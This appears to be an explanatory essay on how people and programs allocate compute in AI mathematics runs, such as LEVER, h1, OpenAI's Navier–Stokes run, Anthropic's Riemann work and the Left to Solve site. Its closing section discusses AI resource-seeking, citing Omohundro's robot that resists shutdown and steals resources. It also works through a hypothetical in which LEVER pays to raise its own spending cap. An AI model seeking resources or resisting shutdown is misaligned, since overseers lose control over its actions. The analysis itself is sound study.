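h1's results suggest that a plain loop can do without a designed search, while LEVER beat a plain loop that used the same model. The two findings don't contradict each other. That loop, NearAI's agent, worked in one conversation of up to a million tokens, whereas h1 starts a new context after a limited number of turns. Nobody has reported a direct comparison of LEVER and h1. They used different selections of problems, and even the dollars differ. A million tokens of output from DeepSeek V4 Flash counts as $0.66 in LEVER's accounts and $0.28 in h1's.

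Both teams, like Liu and colleagues, blame long contexts for much of the trouble. To shorten them, Jain and colleagues give each lemma its own conversation, Numina did so for one difficult lemma, and h1 condenses the conversation without dividing the proof. LEVER's advantage over NearAI's agent may therefore come from shorter contexts, which a plain loop can also have.

An experiment to settle this would run four versions with the same release of the model, the same prices and the same cap:

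| Version | Who divides the proof | Who chooses the next goal |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | The model, within one file | The model |
| h1 with optional subagents | The model, which may give a lemma its own conversation | The model |
| LEVER with one price for every lemma | The model, within LEVER's rules | The program, without forecasts |
| LEVER | The model, within LEVER's rules | The program, using forecasts |

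If full LEVER beat the version with equal prices, the forecasts would be useful. If both versions of LEVER beat h1 but not h1 with subagents, the benefit would come from separate conversations, and the model could be trusted to decide when to start one. If LEVER beat all the others, that would be good evidence for control by a program.

LEVER's own 80 problems are too easy for this comparison, because it has already solved 77 of them. FATE-X would leave more room for differences to show. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, h1 solved 43 of its 100 problems under a cap of $14.35 per problem, in a run that had the summaries switched off by mistake. A single run of each version might not be enough. If two versions had different results on 30 of the problems, one would need to solve about 21 of those before luck became an unlikely explanation. Running all four versions three times would cost at most about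 $17,000 with that cap.

On competition problems, h1 with optional subagents would probably come close to LEVER, because much of the effect seems to come from shorter contexts. Burnside's theorem suggests there would be exceptions among longer proofs. The model could divide that proof in any way, but in eleven attempts it never found a division that worked.

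## Moving thousands of agents between famous problems: the Navier–Stokes run

h1 and LEVER work on one theorem at a time, and a person picks it. In September 2026, staff at OpenAI divided thousands of agents among several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, then changed the division partway through. The run ended with a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. People made nearly all of the moves between problems that OpenAI has described.

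Navier–Stokes is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one before September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid with viscosity (internal friction) moves. The question is whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, an event mathematicians call *blowup*.

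### Four versions of one problem

The official problem has four versions, and settling any one is enough, as Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Уравнения, по которым считают* (2026) explains. Versions A and B state that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. Versions C and D state that some flow blows up under a smooth outside force. A and C concern unlimited space, while B and D concern space that repeats periodically.

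OpenAI's staff assigned A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). AlphaProof similarly tries to disprove a statement half the time, but proving a statement rules out disproving it. In the Navier–Stokes run, both pairs could be proved, because a fluid might stay smooth without an external force and still blow up under the right one. OpenAI's agents proved C and D, which left A and B open.

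Covering every version was useful because the one solved first, which includes an outside force, was easy to overlook. Scientific American reports that most experts leave this force out of the equations because they assume it makes no difference to blowup. Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had seen that it might. Their method combines infinitely many smooth flows into one that blows up. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the force in their examples was too rough to meet the official conditions.

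In November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of blowup with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* describes their 79-page paper. The proof means that at least one of versions A and B is false, so the agents that tried to prove that version in September could not have succeeded.

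### Who made each decision

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since August 28. The run began on September 1, and the agents had a Navier–Stokes proof on September 5.

| Step | Who decided or did it |
|---|---|
| Launch agents on every open Millennium problem and a few others | Staff, after hearing a rumor and seeing the new model's benchmark results |
| Give different versions of each problem to different groups | Staff |
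| Add some "easier" problems | Staff |
| Settle one of these, on the Euler equations, in about 50 hours | Nearly 100 agents |
| Move agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and show them the Euler proof | Staff |
| Switch the agents to a further trained version of the model | Staff |
| Pass the best insights from each group to the others | Staff, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex to consolidate the insights |
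| Prove versions C and D, about 88 hours after the first launch | A group of about 10,000 agents |
| Write the proof in Lean, in another 17 hours | GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model |

The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and send messages within their own group. The announcement leaves out the number of groups, the prompts, and the test for a useful insight. OpenAI also hasn't published how a group divided its work, whether some agents directed others, or what made a group drop an approach. In a group of 10,000 agents, these choices probably determined how most of the compute was used, so the best-documented decisions cover only the top level of the run.

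### What the rumor was worth

The rumor that AI had solved two Millennium problems apparently grew out of work by Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had solved neither. By August 22 they had a Lean-checked proof that solutions of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can blow up under a smooth outside force. Quanta Magazine reports that they also had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes.

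A false rumor can still be good evidence if it exaggerates a real advance. Suppose an operator gives each of the six open Millennium problems a 2 percent chance of being within reach of current models, then hears that two have been solved and gives the report a 50 percent chance of being true. Even if the report doesn't name the problems, it can raise the probability for one more than for the others. Martin Hairer, a mathematician quoted in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), recalled that everyone expected Navier–Stokes to be next. If the operator thinks Navier–Stokes has an 80 percent chance of being one of the two, assuming the report is true, its chance of being within reach rises to 41 percent, and the chance for each of the other five rises to 13 percent.

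These numbers are invented, but they show how much a rumor can change a decision. Suppose an attempt costs $3 million and would succeed on any problem within reach. If there is a 2 percent chance that the problem is within reach, the attempt is justified only if the proof is worth more than $150 million. At 41 percent, the threshold is about $7.3 million.

A rumored solution also affects when to give up. Failed attempts normally suggest that a problem is out of reach, but they are weaker evidence if someone else has apparently solved it with similar tools. If a rival is close to publishing, an early answer is more valuable, which favors running many agents in parallel despite the extra cost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a simpler motive. He wrote that staff were curious whether their model could do what Anthropic's reportedly had, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math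 solution overshadowed by credit controversy*.

*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) compares this with computer security, where a rumor that a program has a flaw can be enough for someone with AI agents to find it. The comparison fits best if the rumor identifies the problem. OpenAI hasn't published the wording of what its staff heard on September 1, but they launched agents on every open problem, which suggests either that the rumor didn't identify one or that staff didn't rely on it. But the mathematician Terence Tao was already writing publicly on September 3 about what an AI solution of Navier–Stokes would mean, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*. That was about two days into the run and probably before staff moved the agents, perhaps just before.

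Knowing the pair's method would have helped OpenAI more than knowing which problem they were working on. Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI took up an approach that "almost nobody" else was using because it had heard of the pair's work, and whether drafts they had entered into Codex helped its model. He also objected that OpenAI's offer of a joint paper excluded Alpöge. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs and recognizes their priority on the forced Euler problem. TechCentral.ie's *Stokes, spoilers and the rise of ‘vibe mathing’* reports that OpenAI first said it couldn't rule out an indirect effect through training data, then announced on September 10 that an investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts.

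Like a rumor, a question can be evidence that something has happened. Around the time of the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Claude put the chance of such a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05 percent. According to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Claude later said its biggest mistake was not considering that someone might be asking because the hypothesis had already been proved.

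### Euler as a cheap test

OpenAI's staff attribute the decision to concentrate on Navier–Stokes to the agents' success on the Euler equations. The agents had proved blowup with no outside force, a different result from Buckmaster and Alpöge's. The proof showed that the model could handle a closely related problem, but it didn't directly imply anything about Navier–Stokes, where viscosity tends to smooth out the flow and might have prevented the blowup.

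The operator in the example can quantify this evidence. Suppose the agents would settle Euler 80 percent of the time if Navier–Stokes were within reach, and 20 percent of the time if it were not. Success then raises the chance for Navier–Stokes from 41 to 74 percent. Failure would have lowered it to 15 percent, about level with the other Millennium problems, and removed the reason to favor Navier–Stokes. The test was worth running because its result could have changed the decision.

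The Euler proof also took little compute. A hundred agents worked for about 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours. The whole run lasted 88 hours, so at most about 38 hours were left after the move. Ten thousand agents working for all of that time would use 380,000 agent-hours, about 76 times as many.

The Euler proof may have been more useful as evidence than as mathematics, even though staff put it in the agents' prompts. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the effort, said the agents had solved Euler with a totally different method from Buckmaster and Alpöge's. The Navier–Stokes proof, however, used a method similar to theirs, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

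It is hard to judge how much the move itself contributed. Within a day and a half of the Euler result, the Navier–Stokes groups got more agents, the Euler proof, a better model and one another's insights. Any one of these might have been enough, and a group already working on version C might have finished without them. OpenAI also hasn't reported how far the other groups had come when they lost their agents, so outsiders can't tell how much the move set back their work.

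### The bill

Across all the problems, the agents wrote about 300 billion output tokens and sent 4.9 million messages. Navier–Stokes accounted for about 130 billion of the tokens (43 percent) and 2.7 million of the messages (55 percent). The remaining tokens went to other problems, including Euler.

Estimates of the cost differ partly because they measure different things. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars. TechCentral.ie cites an estimate of about $1 million. Willison calculates that 300 billion output tokens would cost a customer $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, of which the Navier–Stokes run would account for $6.5 million. That figure leaves out the text the agents read, and OpenAI's own costs are presumably well below what it charges.

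*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) uses the number of arithmetic operations to estimate that solving Navier–Stokes cost $2.7 million. The average for nine other problems that AI has solved is $110, so the Navier–Stokes estimate is about 25,000 times as high. Binder calls the figures highly uncertain because the laboratories release little of the data. The $110 average also excludes failed attempts, which made up most of the cost in agent D's sweep.

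The same correction applies here. Binder's estimate for Navier–Stokes implies a price of about $21 per million tokens. If every token cost that much, the whole run cost about $6.2 million. About $3.5 million of that would have gone to the Euler proof, work on the other problems, and finding out which of them to pursue.

### Anthropic's August run: one model directing sixty

A month earlier, a run at Anthropic had left much more of the allocation to a model. Its target was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even integers, has real part ½. The zeros govern how the primes are distributed.

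Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Claude proved that at least 67.2 percent of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, in the limit as more zeros are counted. The previous record was 41.6 percent. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis itself, which says that all of them do. Two Anthropic mathematicians checked the argument, and Claude and another employee formalized it in Lean.

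Even a result of 100 percent would not have settled the hypothesis, because a few exceptions among infinitely many zeros would still be 0 percent of the total. Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* quotes the mathematician James Maynard, who saw no way to extend these methods to the full hypothesis.

The work had two stages, which some accounts merge. Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which succeeded. Sumner then asked it to try again, and it reached the result by coordinating about 60 subagents for a day and a half. The two stages together used 31 million output tokens, about 1/4,200 of the number OpenAI's agents used on Navier–Stokes.

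Anthropic has published far more about the choices inside this run than OpenAI has about its own. The main source is Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude wrote from the logs without human editing. A model's history of its own work deserves some caution, although this one corrects two wrong attributions in the coordinator's summaries. A companion record of one subagent leaves out the model's private reasoning, as Anthropic notes, so readers can see the reasons for a choice only where the model wrote them down.

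One instance of Claude acted as coordinator and did almost none of the mathematics. For each subagent, it wrote a brief with a target, some earlier reports to read, and usually a forecast of the outcome. The subagents couldn't see one another's work unless the coordinator passed it on. When a subagent finished, the coordinator read its final message and decided what to launch next.

The coordinator first sorted the 106 ideas that had passed the first stage's own tests. It told Sumner that none was a partial proof, and used the list mainly to keep subagents from repeating old attempts. Sumner pressed it to attack the problem anyway. After two waves of attempts failed, the coordinator set out six steps, from building a tool for screening ideas to proving the Riemann hypothesis, and Sumner asked it to do all six right away.

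One of the top steps, which the coordinator had labeled a moonshot, led to the result. The subagent assigned to it failed to build the requested object, but found that a related mathematical form had negative as well as positive directions. The coordinator did nothing with this finding for 12 hours. When Sumner asked for more ideas, the coordinator identified a possible use for the negative directions and briefed a new subagent to count them in order to limit the number of zeros off the line.

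That subagent showed that the route was empty and counted the positive directions instead. Suppose a range contains N zeros, of which L are on the line. Zeros off the line come in pairs. Each zero on the line can account for one positive direction, and each pair off the line can also account for only one. If P is the number of positive directions, then

P ≤ L + (N − L)/2, so L ≥ 2P − N

A calculation with primes shows that P is at least about ¾N, which puts at least half of the zeros on the line.

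The coordinator told Sumner, "my prior is that it's wrong," and launched three referees that couldn't read one another's reports. After they found one gap in the write-up and a way to repair it, Sumner wrote, "Push it to ⅔."

The coordinator saw two ways to do this and assigned one subagent to each. The first found a better value than ¾, but it raised the final share only from 50 percent to 50.66 percent. The second looked for a better way to account for the pairs, and after about three hours found an inequality that gives a share of two thirds. A software error then stopped the subagent before it could write up the application. The coordinator found the proof on disk, checked it and resumed the subagent within minutes. Combining the two improvements gives 67.2 percent.

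Of the 60 launches, two produced the core ideas, 30 were attempts on the hypothesis that led nowhere or went unused, and 13 were for checking. Sumner interrupted two of the 30 before they ran. The rest supplied background, side results, a literature review and the paper. Checking took so many launches because the subagents wrote ordinary mathematics, which Lean can't check until someone formalizes it.

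The coordinator was poor at predicting where the result would come from. It ranked the successful step among the least likely, pointed the first key subagent in the wrong direction, and told the second that a different technique looked more promising. Launching many attempts made up for this, since a wrong forecast wasted at most a few hours of one subagent's time.

Anthropic understates Sumner's effect on the allocation by describing the role as mostly encouragement. Without knowing the mathematics, Sumner decided that the work should continue when the coordinator saw no promising thread, that all six steps should run at once, and that one half wasn't enough. Each decision to continue turned out well, but a company is more likely to publish a run like this than one in which continuing led to nothing.

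### The November proof

On November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with an internal version of Claude. Groups from the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for a wider family of functions, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It builds on Sergei Stepanov's argument about a different kind of zeta function, rather than on the August method of counting positive directions.

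This time a mathematician chose the direction. In a note quoted by thezvi, Alpöge describes starting from a simple setting in which two quite different ideas worked together, and steering Claude toward the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then took over more of the work, proposing, for example, how long a crucial chain of transformations had to be, and Alpöge wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line."

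The work took about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. Alpöge's timeline starts on October 6, when OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* describes this weaker statement as a stepping stone to the full hypothesis. A rival's result again came just before a successful effort, but this time the result was public and true, and others could study its proof.

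Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing the work used, as Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out. Anthropic declined to comment, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. The accounts of Alpöge's note also don't give the number of agents or list any abandoned approaches.

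The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, which gives a rough idea of the scale. At ten tokens a line, the finished text alone would come to 170 million tokens, more than five times everything Claude wrote in the August run. The total was probably much larger, since a model usually writes many drafts and failed attempts for each proof that Lean accepts.

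## Choosing from public lists of open problems

OpenAI and Anthropic aimed their largest runs at a few famous problems. Anyone with a subscription to a coding agent can now choose from tens of thousands of other open problems on public lists. On November 26, 2026, an 18-year-old engineering student in France opened one such site, Left to Solve. It lists more than 60,000 problems, according to Kommersant's *Во Франции запустили сайт Left to Solve*. By November 30, the site reported that 2,616 of them had been solved, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems*.

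### How Left to Solve works

Participants connect an agent such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex to the site. IBTimes UK's *Teenager Builds AI Maths Platform Between Classes* (2026) reports that they can assign the agent a problem. They can also let it pick one. The agent writes a proof and submits it for checking in Lean. If the proof passes, the site adds it to a public record that credits the participant, the agent and the model. A leaderboard compares their contributions.

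Lean can't detect a formal statement that misstates the problem or a result that is already known, so the site has separate categories for proofs awaiting review, known results, and solutions to misstated problems. Its activity page documents cases in which an agent gave a valid proof of a misstated problem. Tom's Guide doesn't break down the 2,616 by category, so the number of new results could be well below that.

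Entries can also be out of date. Kommersant names the Riemann hypothesis among the site's unsolved problems, although Alpöge had released a proof six days before the site opened.

Bespoke Labs' *ConjectureBench*, a list of 14,865 problems, also lets any person or model pick one and start working on it. Bespoke Labs asks solvers to report results on GitHub with whatever validation they have, so a claimed result may not come with a Lean proof.

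Many agents choose separately how to spend compute on lists like these, so those that look for the same kind of problem will sometimes duplicate one another's work. If 500 agents each picked one problem at random from 60,000, about two pairs of agents would pick the same problem, compared with about 125 pairs if they all picked at random from the 1,000 that looked easiest.

Duplication is a bigger danger when tasks depend on one another. Columbia University's DAPLab runs Prove2Me, a platform that splits large theorems into small "missions" and records the dependencies between them. Claude used it to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. Earlier attempts without the platform failed because the agents lost track of dependencies and repeated work.

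### What a count of solutions measures

Most of the problems solved on Left to Solve come from the OEIS, the encyclopedia of integer sequences, according to Kommersant. Two earlier benchmarks show how much the success rate depends on the source of the problems. Claude Fable 5 solved 44 of 100 conjectures from *OEIS Open* with a limit of $200 per conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom gave the same model up to $300 for each of their 68 Erdős conjectures, and it solved none. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 percent of the OEIS conjectures and none of the Erdős conjectures. The agent used on the Erdős conjectures had some extra tools, but these had made no difference on the OEIS conjectures, so the gap comes mainly from the choice of problems.

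The two lists were compiled with nearly opposite aims. Gemini was instructed to avoid famous problems, while Bloom went through 652 open Erdős problems looking for the most difficult and interesting. The prolific mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun proposed 37 percent of the OEIS conjectures, and 47 percent of them concern sequences whose entries cite no literature.

Those benchmarks included attempts at every problem on their lists. Left to Solve's 2,616 solutions are about 4 percent of its collection, but this isn't a success rate, because agents may never have tried most of the other problems. A participant can raise the count by skipping problems that look hard.

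*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model behind OpenAI's mass release of October 6 produced results on 372 of the 4,000 problems it attempted, or 9.3 percent. OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved, so the rate of complete solutions is about 5.9 percent. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45 percent. Unless the model got worse, the earlier problems were probably easier or received more compute.

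Agents that look for easy problems also tend to pick faulty ones. Suppose a list has 1,000 problems, of which 50 are misstated, and an agent can solve 80 percent of the misstated problems and 10 percent of the others. It would solve 40 misstated problems and 95 sound ones, so misstated problems would make up about 30 percent of its solutions but only 5 percent of the list. The share would probably be higher still if the agent stopped after the solutions that took the least compute.

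OEIS contributors found errors in the formal statements within hours of Adamczewski announcing the benchmark's results on their mailing list. One statement had confused two sequences. Another was meant to say that a(n) exists for every positive integer n, but the Lean version also allowed zero, and the "disproof" took n = 0. These two solutions cost about a dollar or less each. Adamczewski (2026), in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, recommends skepticism about any conjecture settled for less than $5.

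A $5 threshold is a useful warning, but it would probably flag many sound results too, because GPT-5.5's successes on *OEIS Open* cost only $6 on average. Another contributor, D. S. McNeil, suggested a separate category for cases in which a model identifies the mistake. In the n = 0 case, a model's plain-English version of the Lean proof had included a note that zero isn't positive.

### A month on Conway's conjecture

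The programmer Dan Abramov wanted to find out whether someone with little mathematical training could pick an open problem and have a model solve it. In *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway's Conjecture*, Abramov (2026) describes looking for a problem that appealed to him, with little regard for which was easiest.

Abramov chose the field of surreal numbers because he found it beautiful. John Conway's surreal numbers include the real numbers and infinite ones such as ω, which is larger than every ordinary whole number. Abramov asked Claude which unsolved problems in the field attracted it most, told it to read more and follow its curiosity, and then asked it to choose one and "be bold".

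Claude chose a conjecture that Conway posed in 1976 about *omnific integers*, the surreal counterpart of whole numbers. It says that if ab = cd, there are omnific integers e, f, g and h for which

a = ef, b = gh, c = eg, d = fh

Ordinary whole numbers have this property. For example, the two sides of 10 × 21 = 6 × 35 group the same four pieces differently, as (2 × 5) × (3 × 7) and (2 × 3) × (5 × 7).

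The property can fail in other number systems. One example is the positive whole numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, which are 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on. In this system, 9 × 49 = 21 × 21, but 9 can only be split as 1 × 9, and 9 doesn't divide 21. The factors needed, 3 and 7, aren't in the system. Conway conjectured that the property holds for the omnific integers.

Claude gave two reasons for choosing the conjecture. Recent work by L'Innocente and Mantova had reduced it to a question about certain infinite series, which suggested that a proof might be within reach. Claude also said that it was the last of Conway's own conjectures about these numbers still open, and that the book that introduced it was in its fiftieth year. Abramov still doesn't know whether it was the last one, but accepted the problem because of the anniversary.

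Before committing to the conjecture, Abramov asked whether it could be stated concisely in Lean. He reasoned that he could never persuade anyone to look at a proof otherwise. This was a sensible test for someone who couldn't judge the mathematics, but it excludes problems that need long definitions, even important ones.

Abramov initially planned to ask Claude for the whole solution at once. Claude chose which papers to read, and Abramov converted them to text so that it wouldn't have to keep decoding PDFs. He then told Claude to look for a counterexample, as it had suggested, and to use all his tokens if necessary. These attempts failed badly. If Abramov's later proof is correct, no counterexample exists.

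Abramov continued in his free time for a month and used what he calls a "boatload" of tokens. This produced a Lean proof that passed a public registry's automated checks. A few people who know both Lean and the field also looked at the formal statement and thought it was correct.

Claude therefore chose the problem, the reading and the first method to try. Abramov chose the field, decided which reasons counted, required a statement that others could check, and kept going after the early failures. His persistence led to a success, but as with the companies' published runs, one success doesn't show how often the same approach would work.

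### Eighty minor results or one major one

If a leaderboard gave every solution one point, Abramov's month of work would score the same as a one-dollar proof about an obscure sequence. The best strategy would be to choose the problems with the highest chance of success per dollar, regardless of how valuable the results are.

In the sweeps compared earlier, a solution cost at most $127 on the OEIS list and $10,200 on FrontierMath Erdős, including failed attempts. The sweeps used different models, but at those prices, solving one of Bloom's problems costs as much as settling about 80 OEIS conjectures. The OEIS list is therefore the better choice for getting the most solutions, but a mathematician who values one of Bloom's problems more than 80 OEIS conjectures should choose Bloom's list.

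Problem 1 on Bloom's list dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The first n powers of 2 always work, and the largest of them is 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of any such set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that the largest member can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes.

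Two of four attempts at that disproof succeeded, but they cost $405 and $1,384, so the result doesn't count toward the benchmark score, which has a $300 limit. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures for more than $220,000 in total. That is more than $44,000 per solution, about the cost of 350 OEIS conjectures.

AI companies have a similar incentive to choose problems whose results they can count. Mohammed Abouzaid, a mathematician at Stanford, argues in Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026) that they favor results they can measure automatically, and often recast research questions to suit current technology. OpenAI's run on Navier–Stokes shows that companies sometimes attempt hard problems, but a famous problem also brings publicity. Neither ease of measurement nor publicity leads companies to choose the unglamorous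 questions that specialists most need answered.

### How mathematicians would choose

In Bloom's method, an expert picks the problems in advance. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal, and no solution was supposed to immediately settle another problem on the list. Bloom calls the selection "very personal and subjective" and admits a bias toward favorite topics. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which all sums of two members are different. But because the list was fixed before the models ran, nobody could change it to make the models' results look better.

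For another benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, the research group Epoch AI uses the opinions of several mathematicians, and an editorial board helps judge how significant the problems are, according to *About FrontierMath*. A call for new problems on the website of 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics video channel, requires that at least two professional mathematicians have tried each problem, and that a solution be publishable and likely to lead to more mathematics. An ordinary computer program must also be able to check the answer in under an hour. This condition excludes most general theorems, so even a careful choice of important problems can favor those that are easy to check.

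Abouzaid's project, First Proof, instead takes problems from mathematicians' current research. In the first round, 11 mathematicians contributed ten questions that they had recently solved but not published. This guarantees that the problems are solvable and that someone needed the answers. The proofs are in ordinary prose, so people have to check them. In the second round, 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions, and AI systems produced at least one passing solution for seven of the ten problems.

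All three methods leave people to judge which problems are important. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician who helped organize First Proof, thinks AI has yet to master this. In The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), she compares a badly chosen question to a geologist's asking for the average color of a rock on Earth. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, Terence Tao argues that mathematicians can no longer aim only to solve as many problems as possible, and must also decide which results matter and make them understandable. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medalist, fears a vast literature that no human community really understands.

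There are good reasons to solve the easy problems anyway. Bloom started the Erdős Problems website partly in the hope that modern techniques would resolve the obscure ones and leave a core of interesting, difficult problems (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Small results can also be useful in their own areas. A contributor has begun adding the new proofs to OEIS entries, where anyone who looks up those sequences will find them.

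Trying many open problems may also produce important results that nobody expected to be within reach. Tao predicted in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that AI would soon attempt thousands of conjectures and might solve a few high-profile ones. In August, OpenAI announced that Astra had proved the existence of non-sofic groups, a central question in group theory. According to thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, two models that were already public also proved it. They may not have done so earlier because nobody had asked them to, or had asked in the right way.

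Trying every problem on a list with a small budget is therefore easy to justify, even if most of the results are minor. These attempts would be more useful if sites also published the failures, with the model and the amount spent, so that others could avoid repeating them. A problem's importance matters more in deciding which problems get a second, larger budget and which proofs people read. At one hour per proof, one mathematician would need more than a year of full-time work to read Left to Solve's first 2,616 solutions.

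## Whether allocating compute is planning about the world

On Left to Solve, an agent may choose its own problem, but the participant pays for its tokens. The table compares who makes these decisions in the main cases. "No" in the last column means the published design gives the system no action for getting more than its budget.

| Case | What it divides | Who sets the target | Who sets the budget | What ends the work | Prediction behind the choice | Can the system get more? |
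|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof's training scheduler | Simulations, among statements | People | People, through a formula | The end of training | None; it counts past results | No |
| AlphaProof Nexus, agent D | Episodes, among proof sketches | People | People: 3,000 episodes | A proof or the limit | Which sketch a rater would prefer | No |
| ETH Zurich router | Attempts, among lemmas | People | People: a price per token and eight breakdowns | A proof or the limit; the router can drop a breakdown | Chance of success and length of the next attempt | No |
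| LEVER | Model calls, among plans | People | People: $3 per problem | A good enough proof or the limit | Dollars still to pay for each lemma | No |
| h1 | Turns, among ideas for one proof | People | People: a spending cap | A checked proof or the cap | None that the software records | No |
| Anthropic's August run | Subagents, among ideas | An employee | Unpublished | The employee and the coordinating model | The outcome of each subagent's task | It could launch subagents; any limit is unpublished |
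| Navier–Stokes run | Agents, among problems | Staff | Staff | A proof, or staff moving the agents | Which problem was most promising (staff's judgment) | Staff could add agents; the agents had no published way to |
| Left to Solve | Tokens, among problems | The participant or the agent | The participant | The participant or the agent | Whatever the agent considers | Depends on the participant's setup |

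People set the budget in every case where it is publicly known who does. This bears on an older argument about AI risk, in which some researchers expect any system that plans well enough toward outcomes in the world to also seek resources. A program that rations dollars, chips and agents could be an early example of such planning, or the rationing could just be bookkeeping.

### Why it looks like planning

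The resources are real, and using them in one place takes them from another. Every agent that OpenAI's staff moved to Navier–Stokes stopped working on something else. On a much smaller scale, the money LEVER spends on each plan it later drops comes out of the same $3.

Some of the programs also predict the results of their own actions. The ETH Zurich router estimates the length of the next attempt and its chance of success, and LEVER changes plans when it predicts that another would take sufficiently less compute to finish. Jain and colleagues proved in Lean that if LEVER's predictions were perfect, its totals would equal the least compute needed for any proof in the graph, counting a shared lemma each time a plan uses it. LEVER compares the predicted consequences of its options and takes the best one, which is planning in the ordinary sense.

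Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that harder problems are more likely to require this kind of goal-directed search. On the book's website, in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, they ask whether an AI could cure a disease without being "agentic and strategic about where it spends its attention". For Alzheimer's disease they answer "Possibly", because a simple drug might be enough. They think cancer is more likely to require such an AI, and aging more likely still.

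Deciding where to spend attention is close to what a compute allocator does. Yudkowsky and Soares also define "wanting" by behavior. According to the site's *Resources for Chapter 3*, an AI wants something if it will "reliably steer the world toward certain sorts of outcomes" and adapt to obstacles, whether or not it has feelings. h1 wants a proof under a loose reading of that definition. *h1* reports successful attempts that took up to 95 hours of active work, in which the model could change its approach after every rejection.

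Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued that an AI system with a goal will tend to seek resources. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) describes drives as tendencies that advanced AI systems will have "unless explicitly counteracted". *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a later presentation, applies the idea to a chess-playing robot. If the robot were powerful enough and its designers careless, it would resist attempts to turn it off and try to steal resources, because space, time, energy and matter help with "almost all goals". Omohundro's argument covers systems that pursue a goal by "taking actions in the world", including those built from theorem provers.

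The argument could apply to LEVER if a programmer gave it just one new action, paying a fee to raise its spending cap. Suppose LEVER has spent $2.80 of its $3 cap and correctly predicts that the last lemma will cost another $0.40. Without the new action it fails, and its published reward for failure is minus infinity. With the new action it finishes for $3.20 plus the fee, so raising the cap earns a higher reward however high the fee is.

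That conclusion depends on the infinite penalty. If the proof were worth $5 and the last $0.40 bought an even chance of getting it, continuing would be worth $2.50 − $0.40, or $2.10, so paying a fee of more than $2.10 to raise the cap would be a mistake. If the proof were worth only $0.50, raising the cap would be pointless even without a fee.

The cap must also be low enough to constrain the planner. LEVER solved all but three of its test problems within $3. On those three, a goal that concerns only a proof and its price could give a planner a reason to seek money. A comment on *Without fundamental advances misalignment and catastrophe* similarly argues that an AI that wanted to run particular computations might take real-world actions to get more compute.

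### Why it may be only bookkeeping

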